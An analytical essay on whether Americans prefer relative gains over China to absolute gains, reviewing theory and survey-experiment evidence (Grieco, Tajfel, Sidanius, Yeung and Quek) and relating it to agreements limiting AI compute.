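# Do Americans prefer relative gains over China to absolute gains? The survey-experiment evidence and what it implies for limits on AI compute

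## What is a preference for relative gains, and how can a survey detect one?

A country's absolute gain from an agreement is what it gets compared with having no agreement. Its relative gain is its absolute gain minus the other country's. If a trade deal is worth $10 billion to the United States and $20 billion to China, the American absolute gain is $10 billion and the American relative gain is minus $10 billion. Someone who would turn down this deal because China would gain more has a relative-gains preference. Political scientists first argued about whether governments behave this way. Since the early 2000s, some have surveyed ordinary Americans about it, mostly with questions about trade and often with China as the partner. Their findings now bear on agreements to limit the computing power that countries use for AI.

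### The dispute among theorists

The argument goes back at least to the realist theorist Kenneth Waltz. Realists start from anarchy, meaning that no authority stands above states to protect them or enforce their promises. Waltz wrote in 1979 that insecure states have to ask of any mutually beneficial deal, "Who will gain more?" If the benefits split two to one, the state with the larger share might use its surplus to damage or destroy the other. In the 1980s, liberal institutionalists accepted anarchy but were more hopeful about cooperation. They modelled states as caring about their own payoffs, saw cheating as the main obstacle to cooperation, and thought that repeated dealings and international institutions could keep it in check.

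Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, replied that the institutionalists had misread realism. On his account, a state will stay out of an arrangement, or leave it, if it believes its partners are gaining more, even when it would gain a great deal. He called states "defensive positionalists" because they all fear falling behind, though only some also want the largest possible lead. His examples involved friendly countries. Britain, France, Ireland and Italy became less supportive of Europe's planned monetary union in the 1970s partly because they thought West Germany was gaining too much from it, and Norway became more supportive of Scandinavian trade cooperation once it worried less about Sweden's share of the gains.

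Grieco also wrote the idea down as a formula:

U = V − k(W − V)

V is a state's own gain, W is the partner's gain, and k is the state's sensitivity to the gap between them. U is how much the state values the deal after weighing that gap. If k is zero, only the state's own gain counts. Grieco thought k is always above zero, even between allies, and varies with circumstances.

Suppose a deal gives the United States 10 and China 20, while the alternative gives each country 6. The deal is worth 10 − k(20 − 10), or 10 − 10k. The alternative has no gap, so it is worth 6 whatever k is. An American who follows the formula refuses the deal only if 10 − 10k is less than 6, which means k is above 0.4. Someone who refuses is willing to give up 4 units of American gains to remove a gap of 10, or at least 0.4 of a unit for each unit of gap. One such choice shows only whether a person's k is above or below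 0.4, so researchers have to vary the numbers to estimate it more closely.

Whether someone accepts a deal depends heavily on the alternative, which Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, criticized Grieco for leaving out. Lieshout pointed out that a state may loathe an ally getting far more from an alliance and will still join if joining saves it from destruction. In the example above, if the alternative were no deal, worth 0 to each side, k would have to exceed 1 before anyone refused. If the alternative were a disaster worth −100 to each side, k would have to exceed 11. We can therefore infer little from a refusal without knowing what the person thought would happen otherwise.

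Lieshout also noticed that the formula is less strict than Grieco's verbal rule. If a state gains 25, its partner gains 60 and k is 0.7, then U is 0.5. Because U is above zero, the state would sign the agreement, even though under the verbal rule it should refuse. Lieshout counted this as a defect, but for survey research it looks more like an advantage, because it replaces an all-or-nothing claim about states with a quantity that can vary from person to person.

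Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, objected to treating concern about relative gains as part of a state's preferences. In his model, states try to maximise their own absolute gains, and whether they care about a partner's larger gain depends on their constraints, above all on whether the partner could later use that gain against them. Where a state would lose more than it could win by using force, the gap stops mattering. In *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a teacher of international relations concludes from Powell's later work that both camps had mistaken an effect for a cause. If worry about relative gains comes from a state's security environment, a theory should explain how much the state worries rather than assume it at the outset.

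Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, narrowed the problem further. He argued that relative gains block a mutually beneficial deal only under two conditions. The states must be unable to commit themselves not to use their gains to extract more later, and they must also be unable to divide the gains in a way that preserves the present balance of bargaining power. The condition about division is a demanding one. If a split of 10 and 20 would upset the balance, China could hand over 5 and leave both countries with 15, and Fearon noted that advocates of the relative-gains argument had never explained why states would fail to do something of the kind. (Survey respondents, it should be said, usually face fixed terms and cannot propose a transfer.)

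The number of countries also matters. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, showed that relative gains impede cooperation between two states but count for much less when there are more than two competitors. Suppose that the United States signs the deal worth 10 to itself and 20 to China, while two other rivals get nothing. It falls 10 behind China but moves 10 ahead of each of the other two. Refusing the deal would keep it from falling behind China, but it would also give up its lead over the other two.

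In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal 1993), Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument instead of confronting it, and that Powell's model, though constructive, left out other sources of sensitivity to gaps. Snidal answered with a further proof that his result did not depend on the disputed assumptions. Even if Snidal is right, his result offers limited comfort about the United States and China. Americans who see world politics as a contest between those two powers are thinking about the two-player case, where concern about relative gains matters most. According to Lieshout, states are also most sensitive to gaps when they are close to equal in power.

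### From governments to survey respondents

These theorists were writing about states, but their question also applies to citizens, because many people judge trade policy by what they think it does to the whole country, not just to their own income. Yeung and Quek (2022) rely on this link in *Relative Gains in the Shadow of a Trade War*, since a person who thinks in national terms may well compare the nation's gains with a rival's.

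Powell's objection also applies here. Suppose a respondent prefers 6 for each country to 10 for the United States and 20 for China. She may simply like her country to be ahead. She may care only about American welfare and fear what China would do with the 20. Or she may have no feelings about China and just dislike unequal outcomes (inequity aversion). All three motives produce the same answer, so a value of k calculated from it can't distinguish between them.

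Researchers test whether the gap affects opinion by running survey experiments, in which they randomly assign respondents to different wordings. Respondents usually read a vignette, a short description of a situation, before answering. Yeung and Quek recruited 1,733 Americans in August 2018 through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and randomly divided them into eight groups. Some read that the United States proposed to remove import limits on China and that citizens of both countries would be better off. Half of them also read that Chinese citizens would gain significantly more than Americans. Everyone then rated the policy from 0 (strongly oppose) to 6 (strongly favour).

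Researchers randomly chose which respondents saw the extra sentence. The two groups should therefore be similar in age, party, attitudes to China and everything else, apart from chance differences, so researchers can attribute a difference in their answers to the sentence. Average support was 4.40 without it and 3.69 with it. The difference, −0.71, is the treatment effect. Because it is an average, it could reflect a small drop in support among nearly everyone or a large drop among a minority.

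A survey experiment measures the effect of what the researchers varied. In an experiment published in 2002 and described by Yeung and Quek, David Rousseau asked people about a trade agreement with small gains for the United States and large gains for Russia, China, Japan or Canada. Support was lower when the partner was China or Japan. Every respondent read about the same unequal gains, and only the partner's name changed. The experiment can therefore show that people mind a large Chinese gain more than a large Canadian one, but not how much the unequal gains themselves reduced support.

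In a conjoint experiment, respondents choose between two packages, say two draft treaties, that differ at random in features such as the American gain, the Chinese gain, the inspection rules and the duration. They usually repeat the task several times. Researchers then estimate how much each feature raises or lowers a package's chance of being picked, averaged over the other features. If both countries' gains vary, researchers can approximate k by comparing the two effects to see how much extra American gain makes up for a given extra Chinese gain.

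### Which answers reveal a sacrifice

By definition, someone who prefers relative gains would accept a smaller gain for their own country to improve its position relative to another. Studies differ greatly in how well they measure this sacrifice.

In a costly choice, respondents can hold down the rival's gain only by accepting less for their own side. For example, a survey might ask whether they prefer that the United States gains 10 and China gains 20, or that each gains 6. Anyone who picks the second option gives up 4 units of American gain. No other kind of question measures this sacrifice directly. But the units are imaginary, and respondents lose nothing themselves by giving them up unless the researchers pay them according to their choices.

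Most of the evidence on trade instead shows that support falls when respondents learn that the partner gains more. Such a fall shows that people care about the gap, but not that they would give up some American gains to close it. A respondent who moves from 6 to 5 on the scale still favours the deal, as the formula predicts when k is small and positive, because U falls but stays above the value of the alternative.

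A respondent who ends up opposing a deal that the vignette described as good for Americans has turned down an American gain, if we take the vignette at its word. That comes close to a sacrifice, but she was not told how large the gain was, so we cannot say how much she gave up. She may also not have believed that Americans would gain, or may have taken the news about China as a hint that the American share would be small. And some people oppose freer trade whatever China gets. If 30 percent opposed the deal without the extra sentence about China and 40 percent opposed it with that sentence, the gap between the two countries' gains could explain a net shift of only 10 points.

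Finally, pollsters can ask whether it is important for the United States to stay ahead of China. Respondents can say yes without saying how much they would give up for it. Someone with a k of 0.05 could sincerely give the same answer as someone with a k of 2, yet the first would readily accept the deal worth 10 to the United States and 20 to China. A large majority could therefore say that staying ahead is important even if a large majority also supported deals that let China gain more.

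### Why a limit on AI compute raises the question

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI systems, in practice specialised chips, the data centres that house them and the hours they run. A compute cap is an agreed limit on the compute that a country, a company or a single training run may use. Two rivals might both want a cap if they thought unchecked competition endangered them both, but an equal cap restricts the leader more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States has 10 units of compute and China has 2, a compute ratio (American compute divided by Chinese compute) of 5. Under a cap of 4 units each, the United States would have to give up 6 units, while China could double its compute, bringing the ratio to 1. Both countries might still be safer than without the cap, so each could gain in absolute terms even though the United States lost its lead. The ratio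 is zero-sum, since any change that favours one country disfavours the other, but both can share in the safety. Powell's condition is also hard to dismiss here, because compute has military uses and China might later turn its gain against the United States. An American asked to approve such a cap faces roughly the choice between the 10-and-20 outcome and the alternative, except that nobody can tell her the numbers.

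## Will people give up gains of their own to keep a rival from gaining more?

Social psychologists gave people costly choices long before political scientists asked Americans about China, and they used groups that barely counted as groups. In *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour*, Tajfel, Billig and colleagues (1971) asked whether people would discriminate against outsiders when they had no personal interest in doing so and no existing hostility towards them. If people gave up gains to get ahead even then, fear of how a rival might use its gains could not be the whole explanation.

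The subjects were boys aged 14 and 15. They guessed how many dots appeared on a screen, or said whether they preferred paintings by Paul Klee or Wassily Kandinsky. The experimenters then told each boy privately which group he was in, such as the overestimators or the Klee group. The boys thought their answers determined their group, but the experimenters had assigned them at random, and no boy knew who else was in his group. Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas explain in *Minimal Group Effect* that this left categorisation itself as the only thing that could produce favouritism. Psychologists call these minimal groups.

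Each boy then divided points between two other boys, whom he knew only by their groups. He believed the points would decide what those two were paid, and he could never give any to himself. He had to pick one pair of payments from a printed list, called a payoff matrix. In an example from Lumen Learning's online psychology textbook, one option gave 13 points to a member of the boy's own group (the in-group) and 13 to a member of the other group (the out-group). Another gave 8 to the in-group member and 3 to the out-group member. A boy who picked 8 and 3 gave his own side 5 fewer points and the other side 10 fewer, but his side led by 5 instead of tying.

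In Grieco's formula, 13 each is worth 13, while 8 and 3 is worth 8 + 5k. The boy should pick 8 and 3 only if his k is above 1, which means he values a point of relative gain more than a point of in-group gain. That is a high k, given that just over 0.4 was enough to refuse the deal worth 10 to the United States and 20 to China in favour of 6 each.

When both recipients belonged to the same group, the boys divided the points more or less equally, but when one was an insider and the other an outsider, they favoured the insider on average, even when this meant giving up some points. It's harder to say how many boys did this, because researchers in this tradition usually compare each subject's choices across versions of a matrix to measure how strongly a given goal influences them, and then average over subjects. The same average can result if every boy slightly favoured a lead for the insider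 or if a few boys chose the largest lead the matrix allowed.

People can also favour their in-group without giving anything up, as when someone splits a fixed pot 14 to 12. Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues judge this favouritism relatively reliable, and they cite a 2025 study that found it in all 20 countries examined, though its strength varied. In an earlier comparison, Americans showed more of it than Japanese subjects. This is good evidence that people readily favour their own side, but we can't infer from it how many would choose 8 for their side and 3 for the other over 13 each.

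### Vladimir's choice

In an Eastern European fable, God offers a poor peasant called Vladimir one wish, on the condition that his neighbour Ivan will get twice what Vladimir asks for. Vladimir asks God to take out one of his eyes. Because Ivan gets double, the gap between them equals Vladimir's own gain. If Vladimir's k is above 1, any gift leaves him worse off than no gift, and he can make himself better off only by wishing for a loss.

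In *Vladimir's Choice and the Distribution of Social Resources*, Sidanius, Haley and colleagues (2007) looked for people who choose as Vladimir did in this story. Their subjects were White undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles, who were US citizens. At the end of a 13-page questionnaire, the students had to imagine that the university's governing board was giving money to student organisations, some with mostly White members and others with mostly minority members. The 176 students who answered each picked one of seven ways to divide the money.

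| White organisations ($ million) | Minority organisations ($ million) | White lead ($ million) | Share of students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 25 | −6 | 11.4% |
| 17 | 21 | −4 | 6.8% |
| 15 | 17 | −2 | 10.2% |
| 13 | 13 | 0 | 55.7% |
| 11 | 9 | +2 | 6.8% |
| 9 | 5 | +4 | 4.5% |
| 7 | 1 | +6 | 4.5% |

Each step down the table costs the White organisations $2 million and the minority organisations $4 million. Tajfel's 8 and 3 would fall between the last two rows, so the trade-off between absolute and relative gain is the same one the boys faced.

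Only 28 of the students, about 16 percent, gave the White organisations more, and just 8 chose the extreme of $7 million to $1 million. Fifty gave the minority organisations more. Far more than 16 percent made a sacrifice, though. The 98 students who chose $13 million for each side gave up $6 million that the White organisations could have had, and 89 percent of all the students gave up some in-group money by turning down the top row.

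Sidanius and colleagues conclude that most students valued fairness or equality above both absolute profit and relative advantage. The task's design supports this conclusion. A student who chose $13 million each was willing to spend $6 million of the White organisations' money to erase a $6 million deficit, but would not spend another $2 million at the same rate to take the lead. A student who only wanted to beat the other group would have had no reason to stop at equality.

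Grieco's formula can't reproduce this pattern. Since every step costs $2 million and improves White's relative position by $2 million, anyone with a k below 1 should choose 19 and 25, and anyone with a k above 1 should choose 7 and 1. But 84 percent of the students chose neither. For most people in this sample, a dollar of relative gain was evidently worth much more while their side was behind than once it had caught up. Grieco's phrase "defensive positionalists", which he used for states that mainly fear falling behind, may describe these students better than his formula does.

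The 56 percent who chose equality are limited evidence about rivalry in general, because they may think that a public university should treat student groups alike. Other students may have given minority organisations more because they considered them disadvantaged. Few Americans would reason in either way about China. The top row is also ambiguous. It has the largest White share, the largest minority share and the largest total, so it would attract both students who cared only about White organisations and students who cared about everybody.

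Students who leaned towards Vladimir's choice tended to score higher on social dominance orientation, a tendency to favour hierarchy between groups over equality, and to see more competition between ethnic groups. The researchers had measured both earlier in the questionnaire. They measured social dominance orientation with 16 items such as "Superior groups should dominate inferior groups". For perceived competition, they asked whether better jobs for African Americans mean fewer good jobs for Whites, and whether the economic advancement of some ethnic groups threatens others. The preference for relative gains had a correlation of 0.31 with social dominance orientation and 0.23 with perceived competition. Both associations held when the researchers controlled for gender, economic conservatism and the other measure.

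How strongly people identified with their own ethnic group did not predict their choice. This is a problem for social identity theory, Tajfel's later explanation of the minimal-group results. The theory holds that people want their group to compare well with others because their self-esteem partly depends on it, so people who identify strongly with a group should care most about its lead. Sidanius and colleagues suggest that their task may have measured hostility to the out-group more than attachment to the in-group, and that the two need not go together. If countries work the same way, willingness to give up American gains may depend less on how attached people are to the United States than on whether they think other countries gain at its expense.

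These are only correlations, and all the predictors together accounted for about 14 percent of the variation in choices. There is some experimental support for the role of competition, however. In the studies that Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues review, priming subjects to think competitively increased bias in favour of the in-group, and emphasising egalitarian values reduced it. The students in Los Angeles averaged only 2.4 for perceived competition and 2.3 for social dominance orientation on scales from 1 to 7, so people in a sample that saw the two groups as rivals would probably have made Vladimir's choice more often. Mutz and Kim applied this idea to trade in *The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences*, where they expected Vladimir's choice to be a minority preference that becomes more likely as people perceive more competition.

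### Reich's question about Japan

Robert Reich, a political economist who later became US labour secretary, asked various audiences whether they would rather see the American and Japanese economies both grow quickly, with Japan's growing much faster, or both grow slowly, with Japan's only a little ahead. He reported in 1990 that most people preferred slow growth in every audience except one made up of economists.

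This choice is much closer to the question about China than allocating points to admirers of Klee is. People who chose slow growth said, in effect, that they would leave Americans poorer than they could have been in order to hold Japan back. Many Americans were worried about Japan's economic strength at the time, and the student data suggest that a sense of competition makes people more likely to give such answers.

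Still, this was an informal poll, not an experiment. Reich asked the people he happened to be speaking to, so we can't infer from their answers what share of Americans would have agreed. He also asked everyone the same question, rather than randomly assigning some people a version about Canada or about equal growth for comparison. The contrast with the economists is hard to interpret, because their training may have taught them to look at absolute gains, or people who already think that way may be more likely to become economists.

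The answers also don't show why people chose as they did. Japan grows faster under both options, so respondents could not choose an American lead. Someone who feared Japanese power would choose slow growth, but so would someone who merely disliked large gaps between countries. In Los Angeles, students who disliked such gaps had a separate option, and more than half of them chose it.

### Rousseau's study of decision strategies

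*Motivations for Choice* (Rousseau, 2002) brought this problem into the dispute between realists and liberal institutionalists. It tested whether individuals choose as either camp assumes and allowed for other rules they might follow, including joint gains (the largest total), equality and altruism (the most for the other side).

It takes a fairly long menu to tell five rules apart. Suppose that someone can choose among the following payoffs, with their own side's listed first:

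- 12 and 14
- 9 and 20
- 2 and 24
- 8 and 8
- 7 and 1

In this invented example, people choose among five pairs of gains, with their own gain listed first and the rival's second. Someone who cares only about absolute gains picks 12 and 14. Someone who wants the largest joint gain picks 9 and 20, which add up to 29, and an altruist picks 2 and 24. Someone who wants equality picks 8 and 8, and only someone who wants the largest lead picks 7 and 1. If the only options are 9 and 20 or 8 and 8, the people who want equality and the people who want a lead all pick 8 and 8, and a researcher who knows only the realist and institutionalist theories will count all of them as realists.

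Rousseau found that people often used one of these alternative rules, such as equity, and that how much they cared about relative gains depended on their own beliefs, the opponent and the context. These findings fit poorly with both theories' assumptions about individuals. They also make it doubtful that each person has a fixed sensitivity to gaps that researchers could measure once and apply to every rival and subject. Grieco allowed for some of this because he thought k varies with circumstances, but a person who wants equality is following a different rule, not just using a different k.

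Some people also switched rules, seeking relative gains when the outcomes were gains and absolute gains when they were losses. Rousseau calls this a mixed strategy, a term that in game theory usually means choosing at random with set probabilities. If one option gives the United States 10 and China 20, and another gives the United States 7 and China 5, someone seeking relative gains would pick the second, giving up 3 units to turn a deficit of 10 into a lead of 2.

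In the second case, both countries lose. Under one option the United States loses 5 and China loses 2, and under the other the United States loses 8 and China loses 17. Choosing the larger losses again costs the United States 3 units and improves its relative position by 12. By Grieco's formula, anyone who makes the sacrifice in the first case should also make it in the second, because it requires a k above 0.25 in both. A person with the mixed strategy makes it only in the first case.

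Because Vladimir volunteered for a loss, his choice is a poor guide to how such people behave. Some studies of minimal groups similarly find that people discriminate more when they hand out money than when they hand out fines. Other studies don't find this, according to Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues, so the pattern is uncertain. Still, researchers could get different answers about the same agreement depending on whether they describe it as a smaller gain or as a loss.

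In the Rousseau trade question that Yeung and Quek describe, support was lower when the partner was China or Japan. The opponent made a difference in this case, but the result doesn't show why, because changing the country's name changes several possible causes at once. Mutz and Kim point out that Americans prefer some trading partners to others for many reasons, including perceived military threats, past relations and types of government. Racial prejudice may also play a part, since the trading partners Americans mainly think of are countries such as China, where most people are of another race.

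### From points to national policy

Among the students in Los Angeles, about one in six gave up gains of their own to get a lead, and more than half did so for equality. I don't expect either share to hold for Americans thinking about China, but the greater willingness to sacrifice for equality than for a lead seems more likely to carry over, because people in Rousseau's study often favored equity too. Much of the apparent desire to beat the rival is probably a desire not to be left behind.

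Even the larger share is little evidence of how many people would reject a real agreement. The boys and the students could set the other side's payoff themselves. Governments can't, and China would not sign a treaty that gave it 1 and the United States 7. If the only alternative to 19 for the United States and 25 for China were nothing for either, someone following Grieco's formula would refuse only if k, the weight they put on being behind, were above about 3.2. A student who preferred 13 each needs a k of only about 1. Many people who prefer equal shares could therefore still accept the unequal deal if equal shares weren't available.

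Choices over a few points may also fail to predict choices over billions of dollars. In *Behavioural Decision Theory and the Gains Debate in International Politics*, Mulford and Berejikian (2002) ran two experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The ratios between payoffs affected cooperation as much as the absolute differences did. Multiplying every payoff by the same number enlarges the differences but leaves the ratios unchanged, while adding the same amount to every payoff changes only the ratios. If people respond to both, either change could alter their choices, whereas Grieco's formula implies that neither would change how they rank the options.

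Small stakes could bias the results in either direction. Points in a lab experiment can't be used to buy weapons, so the experiment leaves out the danger that Waltz and Powell thought would make states care about gaps, and it may understate concern about a military rival. But participants also lost nothing themselves when they gave up points meant for a stranger or imaginary money meant for student organisations. They might be less willing to hold back a rival if doing so reduced their own wages.

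The second bias matters less for public opinion than for governments. Much like a boy handing out points to other people, an American who tells a pollster that she opposes a deal with China gives up nothing by her answer, because her opinion alone will almost certainly not decide whether the deal goes through. A president who turned down the same deal would have to answer for the lost gains.

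## Does a trade deal lose support when China gains more than the United States?

The most direct test is the experiment that Yeung and Quek ran in the middle of the trade war. The two groups that considered removing import limits on China were part of a larger design, which varied three things. The trading partner was either China or an unnamed "Country X". The United States proposed either to remove import limits on the partner, which would make citizens of both countries better off (the win-win condition), or to impose them, which would make Americans better off and the partner's citizens worse off (the win-lose condition). About half of the respondents in each of these four scenarios also read the extra sentence about the gap. In the win-lose condition, they read that the partner's citizens would lose significantly more than Americans would gain.

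Respondents rated the policy from 0 to 6 and explained their answer in their own words. The last column below counts anyone who answered 4, 5 or 6 as a supporter.

| Policy | Mean without extra sentence | Mean with extra sentence | Change in mean | Change in share of supporters (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove limits on China | 4.40 | 3.69 | −0.71 | −10.7 |
| Remove limits on Country X | 4.89 | 4.59 | −0.29 | −5.9 |
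| Impose limits on China | 3.39 | 2.82 | −0.57 | −8.2 |
| Impose limits on Country X | 3.38 | 2.58 | −0.80 | −14.7 |

### When both countries gain

The trade deal lost support among these respondents when China gained more than the United States. If the extra sentence about China's larger gain had no effect, a difference of 0.71 or more would turn up by chance about 4 times in 10,000. The difference is roughly a third of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how spread out the answers are), which is fairly large for a single sentence.

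But 3.69 is still above the scale's midpoint of 3, so people who knew that China would gain significantly more still leaned, on average, towards removing the limits. The gap lowered the share of supporters by 10.7 points, which means that, on balance, about one respondent in nine stopped supporting the policy. Some of them may only have moved to the midpoint, so the number who switched to opposing a policy that would benefit Americans could be smaller.

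The published standard deviations suggest that China's larger gain bothered some people a lot and others hardly at all. If every respondent had marked the policy down by the same amount, the standard deviation would not have changed. It was 1.70 in both groups for Country X, but for China it grew from 1.92 to 2.22, which is more than chance would normally produce. Part of that growth could come from the scale itself, because answers bunched near the top have room to spread out when they fall.

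This experiment can show that people dislike falling behind but not that they want to be ahead, because no group read that Americans would gain more than the Chinese. Yeung and Quek therefore go further than their data in summing up the result as people wanting to gain more than their trading partner when both sides gain. The difference between avoiding a deficit and seeking a lead matters, since most of the Los Angeles students who divided money between White and minority organisations would pay to catch up but not to take the lead.

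### Is the effect larger for China?

Support fell by 0.71 when the partner was China and by 0.29 when it was Country X, and only the fall for China was statistically significant at the 5 percent level. Yeung and Quek conclude that concern about relative gains is particularly strong when the partner is China. However, the two falls may not differ significantly from each other even though only one is significant, so we have to test the difference between them directly.

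The published figures are enough to do this. A t-statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary from sample to sample. Dividing each fall by its t-statistic therefore gives the standard error:

- China: 0.714 / 3.584 = 0.199
- Country X: 0.290 / 1.739 = 0.167

The falls differ by 0.714 − 0.290 = 0.424. Because the two comparisons involve different people, the standard error of this difference is the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors:

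√(0.199² + 0.167²) = 0.260

The difference is 0.424 / 0.260 = 1.63 standard errors from zero, short of the roughly 1.96 needed for significance at the 5 percent level. A gap at least this large would arise about one time in ten even if the partner's identity made no difference to the effect. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.09 to 0.93, so the data are compatible with both no extra sensitivity to China and a great deal of it.

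The share of respondents who supported the deal gives weaker evidence. It fell by 4.9 percentage points more for China than for Country X, but the standard error of that difference, calculated from the published p-values, is about 6 points.

I still think the effect is probably larger for China, based on evidence from other studies. Rousseau's respondents were less willing to accept a large gain for China than for Canada. Yeung and Quek describe an experiment by Herrmann, Tetlock and Diascro, published in 2001, in which Americans most favored trade restrictions when the United States lost ground to a partner that was both rich and an enemy. A new experiment would need roughly 2,500 respondents in the win-win condition, about three times the 850 in this one, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.42.

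Naming China seems to lower support for a deal whatever its terms, and there is better evidence for this simpler effect. Among respondents who read nothing about the gap in gains, average support was 4.40 for removing limits on China and 4.89 for removing limits on Country X. The difference of 0.49 is statistically significant, at about 2.7 standard errors. Average support was even higher for a deal in which Country X gained significantly more than the United States (4.59) than for a deal with China that mentioned no gap (4.40).

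This second effect may partly reflect concern about relative gains. Yeung and Quek didn't tell the comparison groups that both countries would gain equally, because they thought that mentioning equality would make people think about fairness. Respondents in 2018 had heard a lot about China winning at trade, and some probably assumed, without being told, that China would gain more. If they assumed this more often about China than about Country X, some of the 0.49 reflects concern about relative gains, and the 0.71 understates that concern.

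### When China loses

The win-lose condition is a harder test of the idea that Americans want to beat China. Suppose, with invented numbers, that under import limits Americans would gain 5 and China would lose 3. In Grieco's formula, the policy is worth 5 + 8k. If China instead lost 15, it would be worth 5 + 20k. Anyone with a k above zero should prefer the second policy, because Americans gain the same and China falls further behind.

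When respondents read that Chinese losses would exceed American gains, their average support for the limits fell by 0.57, from just above the midpoint to just below it. When the other country was Country X instead of China, support fell by 0.80. The fall would be larger for Country X if people were less troubled by Chinese losses, but the same calculation as before gives a difference of 0.23 with a standard error of 0.29, so there is no evidence that the two falls differ.

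Without the extra sentence, support for imposing limits was also almost the same whether the target was China (3.39) or Country X (3.38). Goodwill toward China was limited at the time. Yeung and Quek note that in the spring of 2018 about half of American adults had an unfavourable opinion of China, while 38 percent had a favourable one.

Removing limits in a way that let China gain more than America scored 3.69, while imposing limits that helped Americans and did even greater damage to China scored 2.82. People who cared mainly about relative gains should have ranked these policies the other way round. The comparison is imperfect because one policy frees trade and the other restricts it, and some respondents wrote that they favoured free trade on principle. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the public wants above all to hold China back.

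To find out why support fell, Yeung and Quek sorted the written explanations from the win-lose condition, setting aside the 13 percent they could not interpret. When the partner was China, answers from people who had read about the larger Chinese losses were 16 percentage points more likely to express concern for other people and 16 points less likely to express national self-interest. The pattern for Country X was nearly the same. Most people who expressed concern for others said they did not want to harm foreigners or make them suffer. Fewer mentioned equality or fairness, and a small minority described themselves as global citizens.

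People don't always explain their own answers reliably, and "I don't want anyone to suffer" is a more flattering reason to give than fear of Chinese retaliation. Retaliation is the obvious alternative explanation, since a country that loses heavily from American import limits may well impose its own. But respondents who read the extra sentence did not mention retaliation more often, and those who disliked risk did not react more strongly to that sentence. Yeung and Quek find it harder to rule out that some respondents objected because the policy would do more harm than good in total, although very few wrote anything like that.

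A wish for the largest total can't fully explain the results. That wish, or simple goodwill towards Chinese citizens, would have raised support for the win-win policy when China gained more, yet support fell there too. A dislike of unequal outcomes would reduce support in both conditions, and so would a mixture of motives in which people mind both being left behind and doing harm. The written answers fit the mixture somewhat better, because more people wrote about harm than about equality.

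Yeung and Quek describe their result roughly as concern for others offsetting concern about relative gains. But their data show only the net effect. Respondents may have felt some satisfaction at China falling further behind but felt worse about the suffering, or most of them may have felt no such satisfaction, in which case there was nothing to offset.

### Nationalists, hawks and Republicans

The researchers also asked three quarters of the sample whether they agreed that "Everyone should support their country even when it is wrong", and classed those who agreed as nationalists. Nationalists were especially sensitive to the partner's larger gain when the partner was China, and they were less concerned about Chinese losses than about Country X's. Hawks and Republicans answered much like nationalists, while doves and non-Republicans resembled non-nationalists.

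We would expect this pattern if rivalry with China drove part of the main result, but it is not strong evidence of that because the groups are small. The question about nationalism went to 1,305 people, or about 160 in each of the eight groups, and dividing each group into nationalists and others makes the numbers smaller still. Researchers also can't assign nationalism at random, so we can't tell whether the difference comes from nationalism or from something that goes with it, such as distrust of trade.

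Mutz and Kim had found resistance to a partner's gains mainly among the kinds of people who tend to be Republicans, so Yeung and Quek repeated their analysis without Republicans. Among the 297 remaining respondents who considered removing limits on China, average support still fell from 4.71 to 4.13 when they learned that China would gain more. This drop of 0.58 is smaller than the 0.71 drop in the full sample but clearly different from zero.

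If Republicans made up the rest of the sample and were spread evenly between the two groups, these figures imply that their average support fell from about 3.7 to about 2.7. The typical Republican went from leaning towards the policy to leaning against it, while the typical non-Republican still liked it, but a bit less. That contrast could matter a great deal for a treaty that needs votes from both parties. But each group had only about 70 Republicans, so the difference between their fall of 1.0 and the non-Republicans' fall of 0.58 could easily be chance. Republicans do seem to have started out less enthusiastic about the deal, so they had less support to lose before they reached the midpoint.

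### What the respondents did not know

Participants were not told how large any gain or loss was. "Significantly greater" could describe gains of 10 for America and 20 for China, or of 10 and 100. Someone with a k of 0.5 would accept the first deal, worth 5 to her, and refuse the second, worth −35. Two people who reacted differently to the sentence may therefore have cared equally about the gap but imagined different numbers. Without knowing the numbers they imagined, nobody can calculate k from these results.

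Some respondents may not have believed the vignette. Yeung and Quek argue that this would have made the effects look smaller, since people who disbelieve a vignette don't respond to it as intended. Their argument is right if disbelief was equally common in every group. It is less convincing if the extra sentence made people doubt the American gain, because those people would then oppose the deal out of worry about absolute gains.

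The vignettes described the welfare of American and Chinese citizens, as much research on trade opinion does, and mentioned neither government. This wording probably makes respondents think of cheaper goods and better jobs rather than military power, whereas Waltz and Powell worried that states would use their gains to coerce others. Yeung and Quek suggest testing a version about countries instead of citizens. With that version, I expect support would fall more in the win-win condition and less in the win-lose condition, because it is easier to feel sorry for Chinese workers than for the Chinese state.

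The policy was also a proposal by the United States to change its own import rules. China did not have to promise anything in return, so respondents had no reason to wonder whether China would keep its word.

The sample is a smaller worry. Mechanical Turk workers are not a random sample of Americans, but the main conclusions held when the researchers reweighted the data to match the population's age, gender, education and party.

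### Later evidence

Nobody appears to have repeated this experiment with new respondents. The nearest thing to a check is *Fairness According to Whom?* (Lobo and Brutger 2025), which reanalyses a different experiment that Brutger and Rathbun ran in the autumn of 2017. It uses data on 2,674 White and Black Americans who read about a trade agreement in which the United States and an unnamed country each cut their tariffs by 30, 60 or 90 percent. The terms were equal if both countries made the same cut, favourable to the United States if the other country cut more, and unfavourable if the United States cut more.

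This design fills two of the gaps, since the concessions have a stated size and some respondents saw equal terms while others saw terms that favoured their own side. White respondents' support was 0.65 points higher on a five-point scale for favourable agreements than for unfavourable ones. Moving from unfavourable to equal terms accounted for 0.56 of this difference. Moving from equal to favourable terms added only 0.09, which was not quite statistically significant. So these respondents cared a good deal about not conceding more than the other country but very little about conceding less, which supports the narrower reading of Yeung and Quek's win-win result.

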